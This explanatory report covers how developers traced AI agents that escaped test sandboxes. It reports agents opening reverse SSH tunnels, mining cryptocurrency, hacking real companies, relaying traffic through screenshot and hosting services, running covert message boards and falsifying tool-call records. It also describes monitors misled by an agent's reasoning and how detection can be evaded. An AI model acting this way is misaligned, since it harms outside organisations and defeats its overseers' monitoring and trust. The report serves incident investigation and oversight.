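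A developer that blocks its agents' internet access without checking that their tasks are still solvable may end up with more suspicious traffic to explain. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on Google Drive files the agent couldn't reach. The agent kept trying and eventually attempted to make the package server fetch the files. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable before they start, because agents that can't finish a task often look for other ways to do it.

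### How Alibaba's team traced its own agent

The best-known case of a developer tracing outbound traffic to its own agent involves ROME, an open-source model for agents from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the episode in a few paragraphs of a section on training data.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. Some alerts concerned attempts to probe or reach internal systems, and others concerned traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team at first treated them as an ordinary security incident, with a badly configured outbound rule or an outside intruder as the likely causes. Its investigation then went as follows:

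1. The violations kept returning at irregular times, across multiple runs.
2. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its system records and its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes, or single attempts at a task, in which the agent was using tools and running code.
3. In the model logs for those episodes, the team found the tool calls and code that had led to the traffic.

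The agent had set up a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control a computer remotely, and firewalls usually block outsiders from using it to connect in. In a reverse tunnel, the machine inside the firewall connects outward, and someone at the other end can then send commands back through that connection. The team also found that processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. None of the task prompts had asked for the tunnel or the mining.

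The second step would be weak evidence by itself. The team's sandbox system can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so at nearly any moment some agent is executing code that an alert could coincide with. Repeated matches are less likely to be coincidence. If a certain kind of episode were running 10 percent of the time, five unrelated alerts would all fall within it only once in 100,000 cases. The team doesn't give these figures, so readers can't do this calculation for the real case. The tool calls are better evidence because they connect the traffic to actions the model initiated.

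The account omits much that an outside investigator would want, including the date, the duration, the number of alerts or runs, any outside addresses, the text of the tool calls and a description of the tasks. The same technical report says that each sandbox has its own network policy, but not how the traffic got past these policies or whether they were in place at the time. It also isn't clear whether the firewall blocked the traffic or only reported it.

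It isn't certain which model was responsible. A reader commenting on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the passage appears among the steps for preparing training data. The team used other models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, to produce examples for ROME to learn from, so one of those could have been responsible. But in the same passage the team also attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning, which suggests that the model was in training. The team may have found the right runs without telling readers which model was acting in them.

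Another reader, in the discussion under *sfv's shortform*, suggested that the agent had unknowingly installed a malicious software package. A reverse tunnel would help an outsider get into Alibaba's cloud, but it is of little use to an agent already inside. The published evidence doesn't rule this out, because the tool call that installed the package would have led to the tunnel and would appear in the model log at the right time. To decide between the two explanations, investigators would need to know which program opened the tunnel and whether the model wrote or downloaded it. The traffic came from the team's own run in either case, but if a malicious package opened the tunnel, an outsider was also to blame.

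A commenter on the first LessWrong post quoted a message on X, presented as a follow-up from Alibaba. According to the message, a model doing a security audit had simulated a cryptocurrency miner inside an isolated sandbox, with no outside effects. That is hard to reconcile with firewall alerts and a tunnel to an outside address, and the message may be inauthentic or concern a different event. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) noted that neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately responded to its questions. The technical report is the better source, but it is the developer's own brief account, and nobody outside appears to have checked the logs.

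### Where the trail breaks

A network record identifies the last machine that sent the traffic, which may only have been relaying another machine's request. This happens most often with shared internal services, such as OpenAI's package server. The gateway logs only the server's connection to the outside site, so the server itself has to record which sandbox made the request.

A package server keeps copies of the files it downloads, so only the first run to request a file causes an outbound connection. The agents that reused the stolen signing key on July 19 found it among these copies, so they could get it without contacting any outside system. An investigator who searched only for runs with outbound traffic would have missed these agents.

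The agents' second message board would also have been invisible in flow records, because the agents wrote their messages as folder names on the package server, which every sandbox was allowed to connect to. The server's own log was more informative because it contained requests to create folders, which installing packages doesn't require.

Relays outside the company are harder, since the developer doesn't control their logs. From July 9, OpenAI's agents used two public web services to get information from sites they couldn't reach directly:

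1. An agent wrote a small web page containing a script and packed the whole page into a very long web address at an HTTP testing service, a site that programmers use to try out web requests.
2. It asked a screenshot service to take a picture of that address.
3. The screenshot service's browser opened the page and ran the script, which requested data from a third site and wrote the answer on the page.
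4. The agent received the picture and read the text in it.

The third site would have recorded a visit from the screenshot service, while OpenAI's gateway would have recorded no connection to the third site. The relay program that agents installed on Hugging Face in May had the same effect. Five minutes after installing it, they used it to run a Google search, which would have reached Google from Hugging Face's network. A developer that approves a destination where anyone can host a program has in practice approved every site that such a program can reach.

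Hugging Face could trace the activity beyond the relay because it obtained the relay's records. Schneier quotes its explanation that, while stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agent logs from the hijacked application on Modal. It reconstructed the agents' actions from those logs and matched the actions with its own platform's logs. The agents had encrypted many of their commands and split them into pieces, but Hugging Face decoded most of them with help from GLM-5.2. Its own network records could not have provided this history, because the application had no direct network path to the production systems. The agents instead sent instructions in through the service that processes uploaded datasets and got results back through public datasets.

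They later used a stolen key to enroll the same application in Hugging Face's private company network. The application could then reach the code repositories as if it were one of the company's own machines, so an investigator checking the repository logs for strange outside addresses might have found none.

When an outside company tests a developer's model on the company's own machines, the traffic leaves from that company's address, which hides the link to the developer, and never passes through the developer's firewall. This happened in the incidents Anthropic reported on July 30, which took place in a partner's test environment where internet access was on by mistake.

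### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In an initial emergency response on July 20, OpenAI cut off all outbound access for its research sandboxes, blocked their access to the package server and deleted the private links between the sandboxes and WebCache. It later removed the package server from that environment.

The plan OpenAI published on August 26 allows outbound traffic from research clusters only to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. High-risk jobs get no internet access, either directly or through another service, though they may use a service that supplies cached web content if a task needs it. Other research jobs can get live web pages through that service case by case. Separate controls around the sandbox and the cluster enforce these limits, so an agent that defeats one still faces the other. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent a compromised service from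 opening new routes for itself. On July 19, agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points into OpenAI's cloud. New alerts cover successful and failed attempts to get around the restrictions, and unusual volumes of data.

The two layers help with attribution because each can keep its own record of the same connection. But the cached web service could bring back an old problem, because many runs will again share one exit. OpenAI hasn't specified whether the service will log which run made each request or which runs later read the stored copy.

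Anthropic announced on August 31 that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. This was part of a security effort that began in April and was mostly complete before the July incidents. Anthropic has also built a classifier to detect when a model in its own evaluations probes its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

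In the larger change, Anthropic has asked partners that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to run these tests, by default, in sandboxes that can connect only to the model's API. The harness uses this API to send prompts and receive answers. Partners should keep the API keys outside the sandbox, check the configuration before every evaluation and monitor the agent's network activity while it works. Tests that need the internet require a separate arrangement with Anthropic.

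In a sandbox like this, any connection to somewhere other than the API is suspicious, and a partner can notice it without decrypting the traffic. But the partner holds the network records, and Anthropic's list includes no request that partners keep them for any period or share them. After an incident, Anthropic would have its own record of the prompts and answers but would depend on the partner to find out where the traffic went.

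## What can stored transcripts prove, and how far can they be trusted?

When an agent escapes a test environment hosted by a partner, the stored prompts and answers may be the only evidence the developer has. In July 2026, this kind of evidence was enough for Anthropic to find three break-ins that no victim had reported.

### A search that began without a complaint

OpenAI's announcement of July 21 led Anthropic to check whether Claude, its family of models, had also reached the internet from tests that should have kept it offline. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday, July 23. Staff found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents. On Monday they informed Irregular, the outside company that had built the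 test environments, and tried to contact the three organizations that Claude had broken into. They reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs. The three incidents came from six of those runs, the earliest in April, and a later search found a fourth incident from January. In each run, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

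| Model | Runs | What it did outside the test | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them | July |
| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | July |
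| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to an outsider's system and read one person's private information | August |

In the library example, the investigators start with a complaint and have to find the run, whereas Anthropic started with the runs, so it already knew the model and the task but had to find the victims. Transcripts suit this kind of search because they contain results as well as requests. A firewall log can show that a sandbox contacted a company's website, while a transcript can also show which password the agent tried, whether it worked and what data came back.

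A transcript can also contain traces of other intruders. During the Opus 4.7 attack, Claude found user accounts in the company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com". "CTF" stands for "capture the flag", the type of exercise Claude was doing, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left the accounts there. Those instances may have been from Anthropic's other three runs against the same company. But other developers' models were also taking Irregular's tests, and an account name alone doesn't show whose model created it.

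Anthropic found the January incident in August, about seven months later, and could do so only because it had kept the transcripts. A developer that deleted transcripts after 90 days would have had none left from January to search.

### Why the first search missed an incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) explains that the July review "relied on an agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly. In an agentic search, an AI agent receives a question and search tools, decides where to look and follows up on what it finds. This can produce an answer quickly, as it did here, but the agent doesn't necessarily apply the same test to every transcript and may never open files that it has no reason to think are relevant.

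The July search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and they included the January incident. The company hasn't explained exactly why the search missed them. One likely weakness is that the search covered only the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents had happened because staff were wrong about which environments had internet access, so the search would have left out any run they still wrongly believed to be offline.

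Searching quickly first was still sensible, because a complete search would have left victims unaware for longer. Anthropic began contacting them four days after the review started. But readers may mistake the result of a quick search for a full count.

### A second search in two stages

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. They also included training environments, subagent logs (records of agents that another agent starts to do part of its work) and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

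1. A first scan looked through all 481 million for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It passed on 9.2 million, or about 1.9 percent.
2. Claude then read those 9.2 million and looked for incidents.

Using two stages mainly saves money. At an assumed one cent per transcript, having a model read all 481 million would cost $4.8 million, while reading 9.2 million would cost $92,000. The first stage also removes a weakness of the July search, because it depends on what the transcripts contain rather than on what staff believe about the test environment.

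The second stage can't recover anything that the first stage drops. A transcript may contain no outside address even though the run reached the internet, for example if the agent started a downloaded program that had the address built in. As a hypothetical example, if the first stage catches 95 percent of incidents and the second recognizes 90 percent of those, the whole search finds about 86 percent (0.95 × 0.90). Anthropic has not published the actual rates.

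The second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is some evidence that the search works, but one that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic's staff also knew about these four when they designed the search, so they were unlikely to choose a method that missed them. A developer could better estimate what share of incidents the search catches by hiding a few hundred made-up ones among its transcripts and counting how many it finds.

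The search also did not rule out milder cases. In October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip that Claude had sent to the police.

METR, which runs its own tests of AI agents, also scanned its records. METR (2026) wrote on August 31 that an initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and promised a more detailed update. Outsiders can't judge how much this result means until METR describes how it searched.

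### How Meta and Google learned of their incidents

Meta and Google have published much less about how they found out. In early August, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited people familiar with the matter who said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed an incident the same day. According to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access.

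eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* adds that Irregular "notified the company about the incident", which could mean Meta or the company that the model broke into. Irregular traced the break-in to the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

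Google's incidents happened in May, also during a test by Irregular. Its Gemini model got into three companies' protected systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying it notified all relevant developers in late July. The public learned of the incidents on September 18, about seven weeks later.

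Anthropic told Irregular about its own incidents on July 27. The dates suggest that Anthropic's search of its transcripts led Irregular to check its other customers' tests, and that Google and perhaps Meta learned of their incidents from that check. Neither Google nor Meta has said whether it had already noticed anything in its own records. If Google hadn't, the evidence was in its May transcripts for about two months without anyone at the company looking for it.

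Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, also said that Gemini stopped in all three cases when it realized it had accessed real companies. This is a claim about what the model understood, and Anthropic later had to withdraw similar claims about Claude.

### How complete were OpenAI's transcripts?

Searching transcripts works only if they are in the store and complete. The best public test of this comes from METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI in July and August 2026. The investigators could compare the agents' transcripts with a separate record of the same events, the message board, which OpenAI had copied from its package server.

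The copy of the board contained 1.2 million entries because agents had split files into many small pieces. The entries formed more than 70,000 messages and files when put back together, of which about 63,000 were ordinary messages.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for traces of particular steps in the attack. To estimate how much this set left out, METR randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI later repeated the test on a larger sample. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share in each test.

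| Test of the first 285 transcripts | Messages about the attack | Traced to an author | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's sample | 15 | 3 | 20% | 4–48% |
| OpenAI's closer search for the same messages | 15 | 6 | 40% | 16–68% |
| OpenAI's larger sample | about 300 | about 75 | 25% | 20–30% |

Allowing for some missed matches, OpenAI estimated that this set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity, so the investigators had been trying to explain the attack without most of the evidence. METR's 15 messages were enough to show that something was wrong, since the range stays below 50 percent, but not how much was missing. OpenAI's closer search also found twice as many authors for the same messages, so the first count had depended partly on how thoroughly the analysts searched.

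OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first set and brought the total to about 1,300. It selected them with a plain text search of ExploitGym runs from July 7 to 13 for the board's location and the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. This rule is much easier to check than the first one because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which steps of the attack matter.

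A text match still doesn't show what a run did, because both the agent that wrote a message and the agents that only read it will match. Many of the matching agents never joined the attack. The search would also miss an agent that never used the main board. Agents exchanged some messages elsewhere, including through Hugging Face datasets and an outside file-sharing service. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through the package server.

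### What a sample of 100 messages can support

With the larger set, METR repeated its test on 100 random messages. For 93 of them, an AI analyst found the exact tool call that wrote the message. For six more, it found only the agent that had probably written the message. It found no author for the remaining one.

Most of the six came from gaps in the transcripts. Some messages appeared on the board after their author's stored transcript had ended, in one case three and a half hours later. Others were sent before a container reset, which returned the container and the agent's memory to an earlier state and removed the recent part of the transcript. The messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it could see messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

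METR concluded from this test that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that their transcripts contained a little over 90 percent of that activity. If a sample of 100 includes 93 successes, the true share is probably between 86 and 97 percent, so METR's second figure is reasonable but could be several points off. A separate estimate, based on when resets occurred, suggested that the resets had erased 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity, which is consistent with these figures.

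The first conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample alone can justify. With 99 of 100 authors identified, the true share could be as low as about 95 percent. If the sample's rate held across all 63,000 messages, about 630 would have unknown authors, but the number could be as high as 3,400.

A random sample is a good way to measure how much of the ordinary traffic a store contains, but a poor way to find the few messages that matter most. If 60 of the 63,000 messages contained the key steps of an attack, a sample of 100 would have only about a 9 percent chance of including any of them. Because the sample is drawn from messages rather than agents, an agent that posted 500 messages was far more likely to appear in it than one that posted two, and an agent that only read the board couldn't appear at all.

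The missing tenth may not be random. METR saw weak signs that the agents' own experiments caused some of the resets. If so, the transcripts are more likely to have gaps where agents were doing something unusual, which is what an investigator most wants to read about.

The result is still encouraging for attribution. METR used the transcripts to trace 93 of 100 messages to a single action by a single run, even though anonymous credentials and a shared server had hidden which run wrote each message. But METR already knew which test the agents had been taking and in which week. A developer that receives an unexplained complaint has to search a much larger store of transcripts.

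### Transcripts without clock times

OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but didn't show when each action happened. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct this with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate it.

METR searched for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between by assuming they were evenly spaced. To test the method, it hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbors. Over about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that METR had read directly from the transcripts were accurate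 to within seconds, and the ten it had estimated were accurate to within minutes.

The 139,000 tests overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster. A hidden time usually had another known time close by, but many of the actions that needed an estimate did not.

Estimates this good are enough to put the stages of an attack in order, but they are much less useful for matching a transcript to entries in a gateway's log. If the gateway logs 100 connections a second to a popular site, an estimate that may be a minute off in either direction leaves 12,000 possible matches. If the harness records the exact time of every tool call as it happens, investigators don't have to estimate it later.

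### Checking a transcript against other records

In small tests, about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined contained tool-call records that the agents had falsified. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, describes the cases they saw as easy to notice. The investigators found no cases in which agents had falsified records on a large scale or changed earlier entries in the stored transcripts.

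The small scale is reassuring about that week in July, but METR can't tell from the transcripts whether it saw every case. Its automated search missed some, including one by the agent that started the message board, so the true share is probably higher than 7 percent. More thorough falsification would also have been harder to find. METR reasonably argues that agents are unlikely to have gone straight from crude tests to perfect concealment without leaving visible attempts in between, but this doesn't rule it out.

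A developer should therefore treat a transcript as one account of what happened and check it against records that the agent couldn't reach.

| If the transcript shows that | Check it against |
|---|---|
| The agent contacted an outside site | The gateway's or proxy's log |
| The agent started a program | The record of processes that the host sent to another system |
| The agent saved a file on a shared server | The server's log and the file itself |
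| The agent did nothing for ten minutes | All of these, for the same ten minutes |

Investigators need to compare the transcript with other records in both directions. If they look for each of the transcript's actions in the other records, they can find ones that never happened. To find actions missing from the transcript, they have to start with the gateway's connections and look for the tool call behind each one. METR's test with the 100 messages was a check of the second kind, and it revealed the gaps the resets had left. It worked because the board was stored on a different system from the transcripts.

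Even then, the second record has to be trustworthy. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough control of the server to edit or delete its contents. METR saw agents try to delete messages during the period it studied and saw none succeed. But it had no transcripts from July 19, so it couldn't check whether any succeeded that day.

### When AI models do the reading

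The three investigators could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The investigators spot-checked what they could and read selected passages themselves.

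METR caught several mistakes by the analyst agents, some only after a while. One agent left out a lot of data when it drew a graph. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that it missed other errors, and thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

The analyst agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

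GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found no sign that the analysts lied to protect those agents, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. A developer could reduce this risk by having a different company's model read a sample of the same transcripts. It can also require every claim about a run to cite the exact tool call, and have a person check that call before anyone names the run as responsible.

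### A monitor that believed the agent

Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested whether its current monitoring would have caught its own incidents. One system, which it calls an offline monitor, uses a Claude model to read transcripts afterward and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness.

The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, in which Claude published a malicious package, because it flagged only about 1 percent of Claude's actions. Claude had written throughout the run that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed Claude's written reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

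Reading an agent's reasoning can still help a monitor detect harm. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor flagged the run only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. The tool calls and results alone didn't trigger the monitor, perhaps because they looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. A developer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person review any agent run where the two results differ sharply. This would nearly double the cost of monitoring, but it would have raised an alarm in both cases.

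In the Opus 4.7 incident, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack when its input included the reasoning. Claude had written openly that it was dealing with a real company's website.

Anthropic says it is making the offline monitor harder to mislead and has added another for incidents like these. Its live monitors for sandbox escapes reliably caught the behavior in its tests. Those tests, like OpenAI's tests of its own monitoring, used incidents the company already understood.

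The same weakness could affect a search of old transcripts, because a Claude model also read the transcripts in the second stage of Anthropic's large search. That search did find the Mythos 5 run again, so the reasoning in that run did not hide the incident. Anthropic hasn't specified whether the Claude model saw the reasoning or only the actions.

### What a model writes about its own beliefs

People can be misled in the same way as monitors. In its July account, Anthropic said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend). Anthropic based this account mainly on what Claude had written in its reasoning. In September, it withdrew the account, writing that "in retrospect, we should have avoided making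 such strong claims."

It changed its mind after several experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. In one, researchers showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions.

In another experiment, researchers returned to the point where Claude was about to commit to its plan, changed the text it was given, and let it continue many times. When they added evidence that the internet was real, Claude wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. The share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. If Claude had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the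 attack less common.

Yet the belief had some effect. When researchers inserted a line stating that the system was on the public internet, Claude never continued by its original route, though in 22 percent of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic found no evidence that Claude knew its reasoning was misleading, and now describes that reasoning as biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue.

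Anthropic also revised its interpretation of the run in which the internal research model stopped its attack after recognizing a real company. In July, Anthropic had cautiously taken this as a hopeful sign about newer models. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts. The original transcript accurately recorded an unusual outcome, which shows that one transcript can prove what a model did in a run but not what it would usually do.

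None of these revisions changed which runs, models or organizations were involved, because the tool calls and their results had established that. But a day after publishing the September assessment, Anthropic corrected how long the malicious package had been available, from about 90 minutes to less than an hour. It also corrected a statement that the research model had broken into several neighboring systems. The model had tried several and got into one. These mistakes remained after researchers had studied the few transcripts closely for weeks, so a first report based on a quick reading is likely to contain similar ones.

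Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine, and METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the incident periods. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). At OpenAI, the investigators had to request each set of transcripts and then work out what was missing from it.

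## What do security operations and insider-threat programmes teach?

Anthropic's researchers could spend weeks on a few transcripts because they already knew those runs mattered. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks, must decide every day which events deserve even a few minutes. Insider-threat programmes face a related problem, because they look for harm done by people with authorized access. An AI developer can borrow from both, although some of their methods assume the suspect is a person.

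### From alert to decision

SOCs differ in size and tools, but most handle an alert in roughly this way:

1. Firewalls, servers and other sensors send their logs to one central system, usually a SIEM (security information and event management) platform.
2. Rules in the SIEM combine related events into an alarm and give it a priority.
3. An analyst investigates. Typical questions are which program was running and whether the activity is still going on.
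4. If the analyst can't explain the activity, or it looks serious, a more senior analyst or an incident team takes over. Many SOCs have a playbook, a written procedure for each type of alarm.
5. The team later reviews old alarms and rewrites the rules that fire too often.

Suppose the 17-minute download from the university library sets off an alarm. The analyst traces it to the research cluster, sees that an evaluation was running there, and closes the alarm as test traffic. The analyst has found out where the traffic came from, but not whether the test allowed an agent to log in to a library. That information is in the task's settings, which the analyst may never have seen. At OpenAI on June 27, responders correctly linked a port sweep to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

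Reviewing alarms can then make detection worse. If analysts close 50 alarms from the research cluster as harmless, somebody will reasonably propose a rule to ignore the cluster, and the next library download won't raise an alarm.

### Alarms that are correct and harmless

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 18 agreed that a person had to take part in the early analysis. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Survey answers varied widely. One respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200. The study's account of how analysts think is more useful than its percentages, because the samples are small and most of the SOCs belonged to security companies.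 The study also predates today's AI agents.

Analysts in the study distinguished a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security happened, from a "benign trigger", where the rule matched exactly what it was written to match but the activity had a legitimate reason. Most of the alarms they complained about were benign triggers. One SOC's customer sold a piece of furniture whose name contained "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the SOC couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack would look the same.

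An agent in a hacking test produces many benign triggers, because its task is to scan ports and try passwords. An alarm from an agent that is acting outside the test is easy to miss among so many harmless ones.

Analysts need to know what is supposed to be happening on the network, and often nobody tells them. In another SOC, the team spotted a huge amount of unfamiliar diagnostic traffic and asked the networking staff who sat next to them, but they didn't recognise it either. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling either group. An AI developer could avoid this by having research teams announce each test to the SOC. The announcement should state what the agents may contact, which accounts they may use and when the test ends, so that analysts can close alarms that fit the description and have a reason to keep the others open. An announcement without these details would only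 encourage analysts to close more alarms.

Escalation can also fail. Before the 2013 theft of credit card data from the American retailer Target, the company's new security tool detected the attackers' software and raised an alarm. Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which ignored it, according to Alahmadi and colleagues.

Analysts should also record why they closed an alarm. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that working analysts often identified true threats but struggled to justify their decisions with accurate evidence. If the record contains only the words "known evaluation", an investigator who reopens the case a month later to attribute an incident can't tell whether the analyst checked the run or guessed.

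### Why a very good detector is still mostly wrong

Suppose a developer searches 481 million transcripts, as Anthropic did, and seven of them belong to an incident. The detector misses none of the seven and wrongly flags only one harmless transcript in a million, which would be an extraordinarily low error rate. It still raises about 481 false alarms:

share of alerts that are real = 7 / (7 + 481) = 1.4%

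Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed that this problem limits intrusion detection in general. The base rate is how common the thing being detected is. People tend to forget it when they hear that a detector is 99 percent accurate. Axelsson's example was a small office network that has a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. If a detector catches every affected record and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the others, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms are real.

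Axelsson worried most that security staff would start ignoring alarms. There were no experiments on security staff, so he relied on evidence from operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, who seemed to lose trust in an alarm system well before half of its alarms were false.

Whether 1.4 percent is acceptable depends on what the alerts are for. If a person needs ten minutes for each of the 488 alerts, reviewing them all takes about 81 hours, which is acceptable for a one-time search that finds every incident. If the same detector were used for live alerts, it would page somebody about 69 times for each real case. If it erred once in 10,000 transcripts instead, the search would take about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work.

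High accuracy figures for monitors are suspect for the same reason, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify more than 99.99999 percent of these transcripts correctly.

### What a second signal adds

We can now add a signal from a different system, such as a gateway record of a connection to a site that the task didn't permit. We assume that it is present in all seven real cases and in one in every 1,000 harmless cases.

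| What the developer treats as an alert | Real | False | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's flag alone | 7 | 481 | 1.4% |
| The flag plus an independent signal | 7 | about 0.5 | 94% |
| The flag plus a signal that also appears in half of the false alarms | 7 | about 240 | 2.8% |

Before any signal, the odds that a given transcript belongs to an incident are about 1 to 69 million. The detector's flag is a million times more common in incident transcripts than in harmless ones, so it raises the odds to about 1 to 69. The gateway record is 1,000 times more common in incident transcripts, which raises the odds to about 15 to 1 in favour of an incident.

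This multiplication is valid only if the two signals fail for different reasons. Two language models that read the same transcript may both wrongly flag the same legitimate hacking exercise, as in the last row of the table, so a network record and a transcript are a better pair.

However, discarding every alert that lacks a second signal would be a mistake. A strict rule requiring both signals would have discarded at least six of Anthropic's seven runs, which took place in a partner's environment. A developer can use the second signal to decide which alerts to read first and read the rest later.

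Narrowing the search also raises the base rate. Among the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, which included six real cases, the imaginary detector would be expected to raise 0.14 false alarms, and about 98 percent of its alerts would be real. But the narrower search missed the January run, which was not in that set.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes another option, waiting-time policies, in which the defender waits to see whether further signals follow instead of acting on every alarm. This works better against a slow intruder than against an agent, as the hours between OpenAI's July 19 alert and the first shutdowns showed. A developer waiting for more evidence could at least cut the run's network access.

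Real SOCs face base rates of this kind. Yang, Iyer, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one SOC between 2018 and 2022, about 79,000 a day. The organization recorded 11 successful attacks in that period, about one for every ten million alerts. Many of the other alerts may have been failed attacks rather than errors, but analysts still had to find the 11 serious cases among them.

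### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the break-ins that Google's security company investigated in 2025. Intruders were present for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days in 2024. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, outsiders told them in 34 percent, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14 percent, usually to demand a ransom.

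An agent that has strayed outside a test has no reason to send a ransom note, so the cases revealed by one are less relevant here. In the remaining cases, outsiders were the first to report the intrusion about 40 percent of the time (34 / 86). Even companies with security teams and commercial tools therefore depend heavily on others to tell them about break-ins on their own systems. An AI developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's system is in a weaker position, because much of the evidence is held by that system's owner. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody ever found, so the true times to detection are probably longer.

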